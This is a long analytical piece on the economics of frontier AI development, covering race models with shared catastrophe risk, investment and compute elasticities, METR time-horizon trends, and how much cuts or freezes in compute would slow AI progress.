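*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a prize and share the danger of a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. AGI would probably arrive during this period.

Each lab chooses a research share, the part of its compute that it uses to make its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. With a research share of 50%, a lab gets through the takeoff period in 18 months. If it halves that share, it needs only about 22 months, because quadrupling research compute just doubles the pace and because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later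 stage.

One lab then wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a month before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating it by about 1.08, and arriving a year before multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning.

Speed also adds to the danger because it leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out every lab's final value. If every lab puts 50% of its compute into research, the probability of a catastrophe is 75%.

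Gan asks what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, but it postpones the lab's reward and gives rivals a better chance of the prize. Gan measures the benefit as a fall in cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A racing lab accepts another month only if it lowers *H* by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

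where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the total is about 0.083. The competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of this.

If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs would accept the month's delay for a fall in danger of just 0.0025, because none would lose ground to a rival and one of them would still win the prize. Three labs slowing together would also remove three times as much danger as one lab slowing alone.

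| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race for a smaller prize (*π* = 0.25) | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but arriving early does not help to win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When arriving early no longer helps a lab win, the takeoff period grows from 18 months to 55. The contest for the prize therefore accounts for 37 months of the 51-month difference between racing and the common rule. Gan also attributes 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability to the contest when removing the contest first, and 39% when first making each lab count all the danger its own research adds. The average is 65%.

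The smaller prize in the table is the closest case to a loss of commercial returns. The prize itself has to shrink by two thirds to lower *π* from 0.5 to 0.25. The labs then cut their research shares by more than 80%, but the takeoff period lengthens by only about 60%.

These results depend on assumed inputs, so we can't treat them as measurements of real labs. Gan takes the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs use half their compute for research. Gan then chooses the value of *κ* that makes the labs in the model do this. The contest looks powerful partly because Gan uses it to explain whatever the other forces in the model cannot.

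The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%. If the probability is below about 12%, the labs would choose a research share above 50% even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%, but the model's figure should be higher than a general estimate because it assumes that labs go through the takeoff period at full speed.

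The larger problem for the claim about investment is that the labs in the model never have to pay for compute. They slow down only because they fear a catastrophe, and if AI were perfectly safe, they would race at full speed even without a prize. A real lab that lost hope of a prize would also struggle to raise money for chips. The slowdown from 18 months to 29 leaves out this effect, which is probably the main way lost profits would slow real research.

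### When everyone shares the findings

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, so none could improve its odds of the prize by working faster. Each lab's research would also speed up the others and add to the danger they all face, so each lab would weigh the whole danger against its own gain.

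Distillation and open-weight models spread some of a leading lab's findings, often against its wishes, so they should also weaken the contest. But the findings spread with a delay. In the model, a lab that stays six months ahead of a copycat still multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.6, so it has a reason to race. Gan adds that labs can keep some research private and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

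Having fewer labs would also weaken the contest. In Gan's model, two labs take 28 months to cross the takeoff period, compared with 18 months for three. A financial crisis that drove one lab out of business might slow the others even if the prize stayed the same size. But the model gives each lab a fixed supply of compute. In reality, the surviving labs could take over the failed lab's chips and researchers, which would at least partly offset the slowdown.

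### Would firms race even if they expected to lose?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms might keep racing to AGI even when reaching it has a negative expected value. The firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and greater competition pushes them toward speed. Once the market is large enough, the danger becomes so great that the expected value turns negative.

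Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm's chance of the prize is worth $20 billion, and its expected loss from a catastrophe is $30 billion if it races and $28 billion if it leaves the race to others. It races because its expected net loss is $10 billion if it does and $28 billion if it stays out.

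Labs can keep racing despite a great deal of danger, but they would stop if AGI were no longer profitable. A firm that leaves the race is still exposed to a catastrophe, but it no longer has to pay for its own research. If the chance of the prize were worth $1 billion instead of $20 billion, the firm would expect to lose $29 billion by racing, more than it would lose by staying out.

Competition can also encourage firms to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, but also that some firms delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Cheap distillation should make waiting more attractive. If every lab waited for another to pay for the next advance, frontier research would slow even though they all still wanted the result.

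Labs that feel trapped in an expensive race might welcome a joint slowdown. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that a slowdown would give them some financial relief, but that no public evidence shows that costs motivated the September 2026 calls for one. Labs therefore have a shared financial reason to slow down, even though each has a financial reason to go faster than its rivals.

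### Slower spending without a loss of confidence

Growth in spending could slow even if investors remained hopeful. Epoch AI argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting products make, and then decide whether to pay for the next increase.

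Each increase in compute takes longer to obtain than the last. A lab can rent a few million dollars' worth of chips almost immediately and buy a billion dollars' worth in about half a year. A data centre that costs several billion dollars takes one to two years to build. Supplying $300 billion of compute may require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait.

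In mid-2025, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it tenfold in about three years. If a tenfold increase took four years instead, growth would fall to about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that slower growth would delay OpenAI's first trillion dollars' worth of compute from about 2030 to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, but only if they used a larger share of each lab's compute.

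The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI considers it plausible that the extra wait is only four months for each tenfold increase. Companies can also build faster than usual, as SpaceXAI did when it finished Colossus 1 in 122 days. Investors might learn to predict profits from test results instead of waiting for products.

So far the labs have been less cautious than this argument implies. Anthropic and OpenAI were still expanding fast in late 2026, without waiting to see whether customers would pay for it. Competition probably explains this, because a lab that waits for proof of demand may find that a rival already has the chips. If the expected profits shrank, the labs could wait more safely and would be more likely to invest step by step. Spending would then grow more slowly long before anyone gave up on AI.

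### How closely research follows reward in other industries

Medicine is where economists have most thoroughly studied whether larger markets lead firms to innovate more. Older people need more heart drugs, so the market for heart drugs grows as a population ages, whether or not anyone invents a better one. Researchers can then check whether companies develop more drugs for the growing market. Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used this method with US data and found that a 1% larger market led to 4–6% more new drugs.

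Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response to market size. They used worldwide sales and separated the effect of market size on invention from the effect of new drugs on sales. A 1% larger market brought 0.23% more new drugs, or roughly one new drug for every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. They suggest the response is weak because more drugs mean more competition and lower margins, and because companies develop the easiest ideas first.

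Other published elasticities range from 0.23 to 6, according to *Understanding biopharmaceutical investment decision-making*. They differ partly because researchers measure different things. Blume-Kohout and Sood, for example, counted early clinical trials after the US government began to subsidise medicines for the elderly, and found an elasticity of 2.8. Companies can start many more trials without finding many more drugs that work. Similarly, if AI labs cut their experiments sharply, their progress could slow by a smaller proportion.

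The table shows how much research would fall if these elasticities held for losses of any size.

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Elasticity | Reward falls by 10% | Reward falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | New drugs worldwide | 0.23 | −2% | −15% |
| Typical earlier study, according to Dubois and colleagues | New drugs | 0.5 | −5% | −29% |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Early clinical trials | 2.8 | −26% | −86% |
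| Acemoglu and Linn, lower figure | New drugs in the US | 4 | −34% | −94% |

Tax credits are a different test, because they make research cheaper without making its results more valuable. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D tax credits work?*, examined nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997. When the cost of research fell by 10%, companies did about 1% more of it at first but almost 10% more in the long run.

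*How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) used more detailed records from 19 countries and found an overall response about half as strong as this long-run figure. Smaller companies that did relatively little research responded strongly, with elasticities beyond −1.5, while large companies that did a lot hardly responded at all. One reason is that small and young companies find it harder to borrow, so a tax credit lets them do research they could not otherwise afford.

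The most useful lesson for AI is probably the delay between a crash and cuts to research. A lab's research budget could look reassuring in the year after a crash even if a large cut was coming.

The exact elasticities are less useful, because the higher drug estimates may exaggerate how much research would fall if a whole industry became less profitable. When the market for one disease grows, a drug company can move scientists there from another disease, and this counts as a strong response even if total research stays the same. If all of AI became less profitable, money and people would have to leave the field altogether, which is a bigger step than moving between diseases.

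The value of being first to AGI depends much more on opinion than the value of a new drug does. A drug company can often predict how many people will have heart disease in ten years, and a patent protects its drug from copies for a while. But investors could quickly lower their estimate of a firm's chance of being first to AGI from 10% to 5%, which would halve the expected value of the prize. Even with the modest elasticity of 0.5 that earlier drug studies typically found, research would eventually fall by about 29%.

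The tax studies also suggest that labs would not all react alike. Google resembles the large, research-intensive companies that barely respond to a change in the cost of research, and it has profits from other businesses. OpenAI does as much research for its size, but it is young and relies on outside money, so its reaction would probably be closer to that of companies that struggle to borrow. Appelt and colleagues found that smaller companies' stronger response came from spending on staff and materials. Their spending on machinery and buildings, which a company can sell or borrow against, responded no more than large companies' spending did.

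## How much slower would AI improve with less compute?

If investors lost interest, a lab could end up with fewer chips than it had planned for. No frontier lab has been through this yet, so estimates of how much it would slow progress come from models. The simplest is the proportional model by Whitfill and colleagues, which has two equations.

### Why halving the growth of compute halves progress

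The first equation gives a model's time horizon, *Y*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*C* is the compute that goes into training the model and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes how research improves the algorithms:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute a lab spends on experiments, *λ* measures how much running more experiments helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. If *β* is 1, doubling the efficiency of a lab's algorithms halves the percentage gain from the same experiments.

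So steady progress requires ever more compute. If *E* grows at a constant rate, *E*^*λ* grows *λ* times as fast. Research speeds up when *A*^*β* grows more slowly than *E*^*λ*, because the ratio *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β* rises, and slows down when *A*^*β* grows faster. The growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of compute.

Effective compute grows at the combined rate of *C* and *A*. Let *γ* be the percentage increase in time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant, because both compute and time horizon grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's research compute, then

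growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute (for example, from two doublings a year to one) halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The table applies the paper's estimates, *γ* = 0.454 and *λ*/*β* = 0.95, to three rates of compute growth.

| Research compute grows | Algorithms improve | Effective compute grows | Time horizon doubles every |
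|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3.7-fold a year | 15-fold a year | 7 months |
| 2-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year | 3.9-fold a year | 14 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 2.2-fold a year | 23 months |

The last row roughly describes what happens if investors keep spending the same amount every year and only better chips add compute. Progress would eventually be 3.4 times slower. Genewein and colleagues assume that algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of budgets, so in their accounting flat spending slows the growth of effective compute by a factor of only 1.6. Most of the disagreement about the claim is over whether algorithmic progress depends on budgets.

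The slowdown would be gradual. If *β* is 1, algorithmic progress gets halfway to its new pace in seven or eight months, whether the growth of compute halves or spending goes flat. Getting nine tenths of the way takes about two and a half years if compute growth halves and more than three if spending goes flat. A lab's results could look healthy for several months after its investors stopped adding money.

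### A test on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models. The models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in size and training compute. If *γ* is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

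A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (*R*² = 0.906). The 30 data points covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The trend flattened at the highest levels of compute, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. Correcting for this raised the *R*² to 0.949.

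The paper does not treat this as decisive, because it estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and some flattening remained after the correction. The test shows that more training compute makes a better model when the algorithms stay the same, which few people doubt. It does not address the second equation, in which algorithmic progress depends on compute. That half of the theory is contested, and the evidence for it is mostly that algorithmic progress and compute grew together for six years. Research staff grew over the same period, so the trend cannot show whether compute or staff mattered more.

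### The forecast and what happened next

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than it otherwise would.

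Delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown starts. They would also be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. In a version of the model that allows for it, the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the model implied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons by giving models tasks and timing or estimating how long skilled people take to do them. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the true value could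 have been from 5 to 66 hours.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-5 managed a little over two hours in August 2025. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would not have reached a working week until about January 2028.

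The slowdown was not forecast to start until 2028, so these results cannot show whether it will happen. But they do test the forecast's assumption that the rate of progress is proportional to the growth of compute. If progress depended only on that growth, doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven would require research compute to grow about 15-fold a year instead of fourfold. It grew far more slowly than that. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and better chips multiply that growth by only about 1.5.

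One explanation is that labs have moved a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this helped time horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects the pace to fall back once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget. If that is right, labs have been benefiting from a one-off gain and will depend more on new compute once it runs out.

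Another possibility is that the measurements exaggerate progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable, because the test contained too few tasks that long. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. The best models' time horizons passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may not be real. This can't explain fast growth since then, because those models were already past 30 minutes.

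Errors in the human experts' task times probably matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for AI in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's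 data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in OpenAI's data also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

The dates in the 2025 forecast are therefore of little use now. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will complete month-long tasks in METR's tests by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown in compute starts. The argument about harder milestones still holds. AI that can do all of a researcher's work is further away than AI that can finish a well-specified month-long task, so a loss of funding would have more time to delay it.

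### If compute stops growing

If compute stopped growing, *E* would be constant in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation. With *β* equal to 1, the right-hand side would then be constant too, so research would add the same amount to efficiency every year. That amount would be a shrinking percentage of the efficiency the lab already had.

The paper estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which is a continuous rate of ln 3.5, or about 1.25. So if a lab starts with an efficiency of 1 and its compute is frozen, its efficiency rises by 1.25 each year.

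| Years since the freeze | Efficiency with frozen compute | Efficiency if compute had kept growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 150 |
| 8 | 11 | 22,500 |

After four years, the lab's algorithms are 6 times as efficient, instead of the 150 times they would have reached if its compute had kept growing. With that growth, they would have become 6 times as efficient in 17 months. Without it, efficiency improves by 26% in the fourth year and 13% in the eighth.

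With *γ* at 0.454, a sixfold gain in efficiency makes the time horizon only 2.3 times as long. A lab whose best model can handle a week's work would need four years of research to build one that can handle a little over two weeks' work. If compute grew, the time horizon would become about 120 times as long in the same four years.

The starting rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. At the lower end, the lab would reach an efficiency of 3.7 instead of 14 after four years.

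Even if a lab's chip budget stayed flat, its compute would keep growing, because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. To hold its compute constant, the lab would have to cut chip spending by about a third every year. A compute freeze is therefore best treated as a middle case between flat spending and a collapse in spending.

The AI Futures Model, a more detailed simulation by the AI Futures Project, gives a similar picture but shows how much the timing matters. With the settings of one of the group's more bullish forecasters, it originally predicted that AI would fully automate coding in 2030. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039, so the remaining progress took about four times as long. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2029, the date moved by only about a year. By then the lab already had most of the chips it needed.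 (The group now expects all of this sooner, so the dates are out of date, but the effect of timing should remain.)

### A tenfold cut

In a severe bust, a lab would lose compute it already had. A 2026 analysis built on the AI Futures Model estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make progress about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The earlier hypothetical lab, for example, would go from 45 chips to 4.5 for experiments, and from 5 chips to 0.5 for its final training run.

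A short derivation shows why the answer is less than ten. Let *X* be the total effective compute that has gone into the lab's best model so far, *T* the compute the lab uses for training each year, and *A* the efficiency of its algorithms. The lab adds *A* × *T* to *X* each year, so the pace of progress is *A* × *T* / *X*.

When *T* falls tenfold, the pace immediately falls tenfold. But research continues, and better algorithms make each remaining chip more productive, so the pace recovers until *X* and *A* are growing at the same rate. Let *N* be the slowdown that remains, found by comparing the lab's pace with that of an identical lab that kept its compute, each measured when it reaches the same capability.

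1. *X* is the same for both labs. *T* is ten times lower in the lab that made the cut, but its pace is only *N* times lower. Its algorithms must therefore be 10/*N* times as efficient, which is possible because it took longer to get there.
2. The research effort of this lab is 10^*ε* times lower, where *ε* is the elasticity of research effort to compute (the same role that *λ* had before).
3. Its better algorithms are also harder to improve, by a factor of (10/*N*)^*β*.
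4. Combining the last two steps gives *N* = 10^*ε* × (10/*N*)^*β*. Solving for *N* gives

*N* = 10^((*ε* + *β*)/(1 + *β*))

If better algorithms are very hard to find (*β* is large), the lab cannot compensate for its missing chips, and *N* approaches 10. If ideas never get harder to find (*β* is close to zero), the slowdown is just the loss of research effort, 10^*ε*.

The AI Futures Model assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments multiplies research effort by about 2.5, which makes *ε* about 0.4. The table shows *N* for this value of *ε*, a lower one and a higher one.

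| | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| *ε* = 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| *ε* = 0.75 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.1 |

The same formula applies to smaller cuts, with another number in place of the 10. With *ε* = 0.4 and *β* = 1.7, a lab that loses half its research compute becomes 1.7 times slower. The lab in the earlier example, which protects its customers and gives up its short contracts, loses 60% of its research compute and takes about twice as long to reach each new level of capability. Near these values, 1% less compute slows progress by roughly 0.8%, compared with 0.5% in the illustration of the four links.

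These figures compare the reduced lab with a lab whose compute and staff are frozen at the uncut level, not one that keeps growing. The slowdown from the cut multiplies the slowdown from the freeze. If freezing compute makes one year's progress take four years, a tenfold cut on top of the freeze makes it take about 24.

### Why some models show a much smaller effect

Several well-known models of AI progress calculate capability by multiplying all the compute a lab has ever used for training by the efficiency of its current algorithms. In these models, cutting compute slows progress only a little, because better algorithms multiply the whole total, including compute from past years. The models in effect assume that a discovery made today improves training runs that finished years ago.

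Suppose a lab has used 1,000 units of compute for training so far, all with algorithms of efficiency 1. Next year it will use another 1,000 units, or only 100 if its compute is cut tenfold. In both cases, its algorithms double in efficiency before next year's training begins.

| | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| All compute × current efficiency | 2,000 × 2 = 4,000 | 1,100 × 2 = 2,200 |
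| Each year's compute × that year's efficiency | 1,000 + 1,000 × 2 = 3,000 | 1,000 + 100 × 2 = 1,200 |

In the first row, the lab still more than doubles its effective compute after the cut. In the second, it gains 20% instead of 200%. The second row is closer to how labs work, since they have to use new compute to benefit from a new method. That need is also why the tenfold cut looks so damaging in the 2026 analysis.

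A lab that loses chips keeps its best model and can continue training it, so its capability does not fall. Dividing the lab's accumulated compute by ten would therefore be a mistake in the opposite direction.

Progress may be slower than even the second row shows. That row applies to a lab that can always build on its existing model, but labs sometimes have to start a new one from scratch to use a different design. With a tenth of the compute, the new model would need years to overtake the old one, and the lab might decide not to build it.

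### How far to trust the estimates

Both models are based on the assumption that experiments are the main bottleneck in research. Whitfill and colleagues leave out researchers, but they calculate that including them would change little. Halving the growth of compute would then slow the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The AI Futures Model includes both human and AI labour but gives most of the weight to compute.

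The value of *ε* comes largely from polling AI researchers about how much their work would suffer with less compute. They know their own experiments well, but few have worked with a tenth of their usual chips, so they can probably judge the effect of losing a few less promising experiments much better than the effect of losing nine tenths of all their experiments.

The models also assume that *ε* stays the same throughout the cut. It could be smaller at first, because a lab starts by giving up its least useful experiments. It could also rise sharply if some methods show their benefits only in large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the need for large experiments as a central question in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. If important advances need such experiments, a lab below some minimum size could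 not make those advances, and the smooth curve would understate the slowdown.

The interval of 3.5 to 8 reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, especially the current speed of algorithmic progress, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. New evidence in November 2026 suggested that it might be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these findings well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

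METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, and they could not say with confidence which assumption was wrong.

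AI may speed up its own development, which would matter most if compute were frozen. Better algorithms make AI systems better at research, so they find the next improvement sooner. This counteracts *β* in the equation, so the slowdown depends on how much harder ideas get to find after subtracting the extra help from AI. The table shows how much a lab's efficiency would improve over four years with frozen compute if it started out improving 3.5-fold a year.

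| Net value of *β* | Efficiency after four years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 26 |
| 0 | 150 |
| −0.25 | no limit, reached after about three years |

At zero, AI's help exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and algorithms improve as fast as they did before the freeze. Below zero, algorithmic progress speeds up even though the lab buys no more chips. (No real quantity grows without limit, so in the last row something outside the equation would have to stop the growth.) Whitfill and colleagues rule out this acceleration by assumption and say that their model applies only until it happens.

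The acceleration at Anthropic does not show that the net *β* is near zero, because Anthropic's compute was also growing rapidly. Its AI researchers run on that compute, and a lab that lost chips would have to run fewer AI researchers or take chips away from experiments. Automation therefore changes the effect of a compute cut in two opposing ways. It lowers the net *β*, which makes the slowdown smaller, but it also raises *ε*, which makes the slowdown larger, because compute now supplies the researchers as well as their experiments. In the earlier table, moving from *β* = 1.7 and *ε* = 0.4 to *β* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.75 changes the slowdown only from 6 to 6.8. Even if AI does most of the research, a tenfold cut in compute could still be very damaging, while an end to compute growth could matter much less than it used to.

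### A Chinese lab that may lose its chips

The closest thing to a real-world test is in China. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI lab, bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented foreign cloud services to train its models. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to such chips in overseas data centres.

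Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that people familiar with the company expect the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. With the formula for a cut and the same values as before, doubling the gap would correspond to losing about 60% of research compute. Moonshot has not said how much of its compute is overseas, so this only checks that the formula gives a believable answer.

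The case is weaker than it looks because so far it rests only on unnamed people's expectations of what might happen. A longer gap between releases also need not mean slower progress if each release is a bigger improvement. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, was already going to be much larger than Kimi K3 and need more Blackwell chips.

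American labs were also making distillation harder, a constraint on Chinese labs that the leaders would not face if they lost funding. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but fell behind, partly because of these safeguards. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that the company says matches models about three or four times its size. An optimist would expect a lab short of compute to make up for it with new designs like this, but one model is not enough evidence of how long a lab could keep doing so.

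Other companies could still use Moonshot's chips. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. In a general loss of confidence, though, few other labs would want the extra capacity.

### Would labs catch up once funding returned?

A bust might delay AI only briefly if labs could catch up afterwards. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines this for a policy that limits training compute and is then lifted. At one extreme, a lab that resumes training jumps straight to where it would have been without the pause. At the other, it continues from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays progress by two years. AI Impacts thinks the actual result would be somewhere in between but does not know where.

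In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, how much AI progress slows depends on whether labs later get the compute they missed. Suppose a lab's compute stays flat for two years when it would otherwise have quadrupled each year, so the lab ends up with one-sixteenth of the compute it would have had. If investors then supply all the missing compute at once, algorithms recover quickly. With *β* equal to 1 and the same starting rate as before, their efficiency rises from 29% of what it would have been without the pause to 62% after six months, 80% after a year and 94% after two years.

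The research lost during the freeze is a fixed amount, so it soon becomes small relative to the much larger research programme that follows. But if compute only resumes quadrupling from its old level, the lab stays two years behind its original path.

Compute growth could resume suddenly if a legal limit were lifted, because companies might have kept their money and perhaps their data centres. After a bust, companies would need new chips, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. Chipmakers that had no customers during the bust would be unlikely to have built one in advance.

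AI Impacts gives further reasons to doubt a full recovery. Labs learn from each large training run how to do the next, so a lab that skips a run will probably do worse on the next one it attempts. Better models also bring in revenue, attract talented researchers and produce useful data, so a stalled lab gets less of all three. Some algorithmic improvements only work at large scale, so researchers could not stockpile them while waiting for chips.

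Idle chips left over from a boom would help sustain AI progress for a few years at most. A bust that ended within a year and left most data centres running would probably have little lasting effect on progress. A bust that lasted long enough for chipmakers to cancel planned factories could delay AI for longer than the bust itself, because compute would still be scarce after investment recovered.

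## Can researchers and better algorithms make up for missing compute?

Researchers at a lab that is waiting for chips can still look for better algorithms. If they find enough of them, the missing compute may matter less. How well this works depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

### Swapping chips for people

Suppose the hypothetical lab has 100 researchers and 50 research chips, and every experiment takes two researchers and one chip for a month, so the lab runs 50 experiments a month. If it loses half its chips, it can run only 25. Fifty researchers then have nothing to test, and hiring more people would not help. If it keeps its chips but loses half its researchers, it also runs 25 experiments, and 25 chips sit idle. Economists call such inputs perfect complements.

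Compute and researchers are substitutes to the extent that more of one can make up for less of the other. Researchers with fewer chips could choose each experiment more carefully, try ideas on smaller models and study the results for longer. Their lab might then learn as much from 25 good experiments as from 40 careless ones. A lab with chips but too few researchers could use software to try out many versions of a method.

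The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures this. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use *σ*% more compute per researcher. Compute and researchers are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The standard formula for research effort, with compute *K* and staff *L* equally important at the start, is

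effort = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The table applies it to a lab that loses 90% of its research compute but keeps its staff. The last column uses the result in the earlier formula for a permanent cut, with *β* = 1.7.

| *σ* | Research effort left | Staff needed to restore it | Progress becomes slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many | 5.7 |
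| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 18% | no number is enough | 8.0 |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough | 10 |

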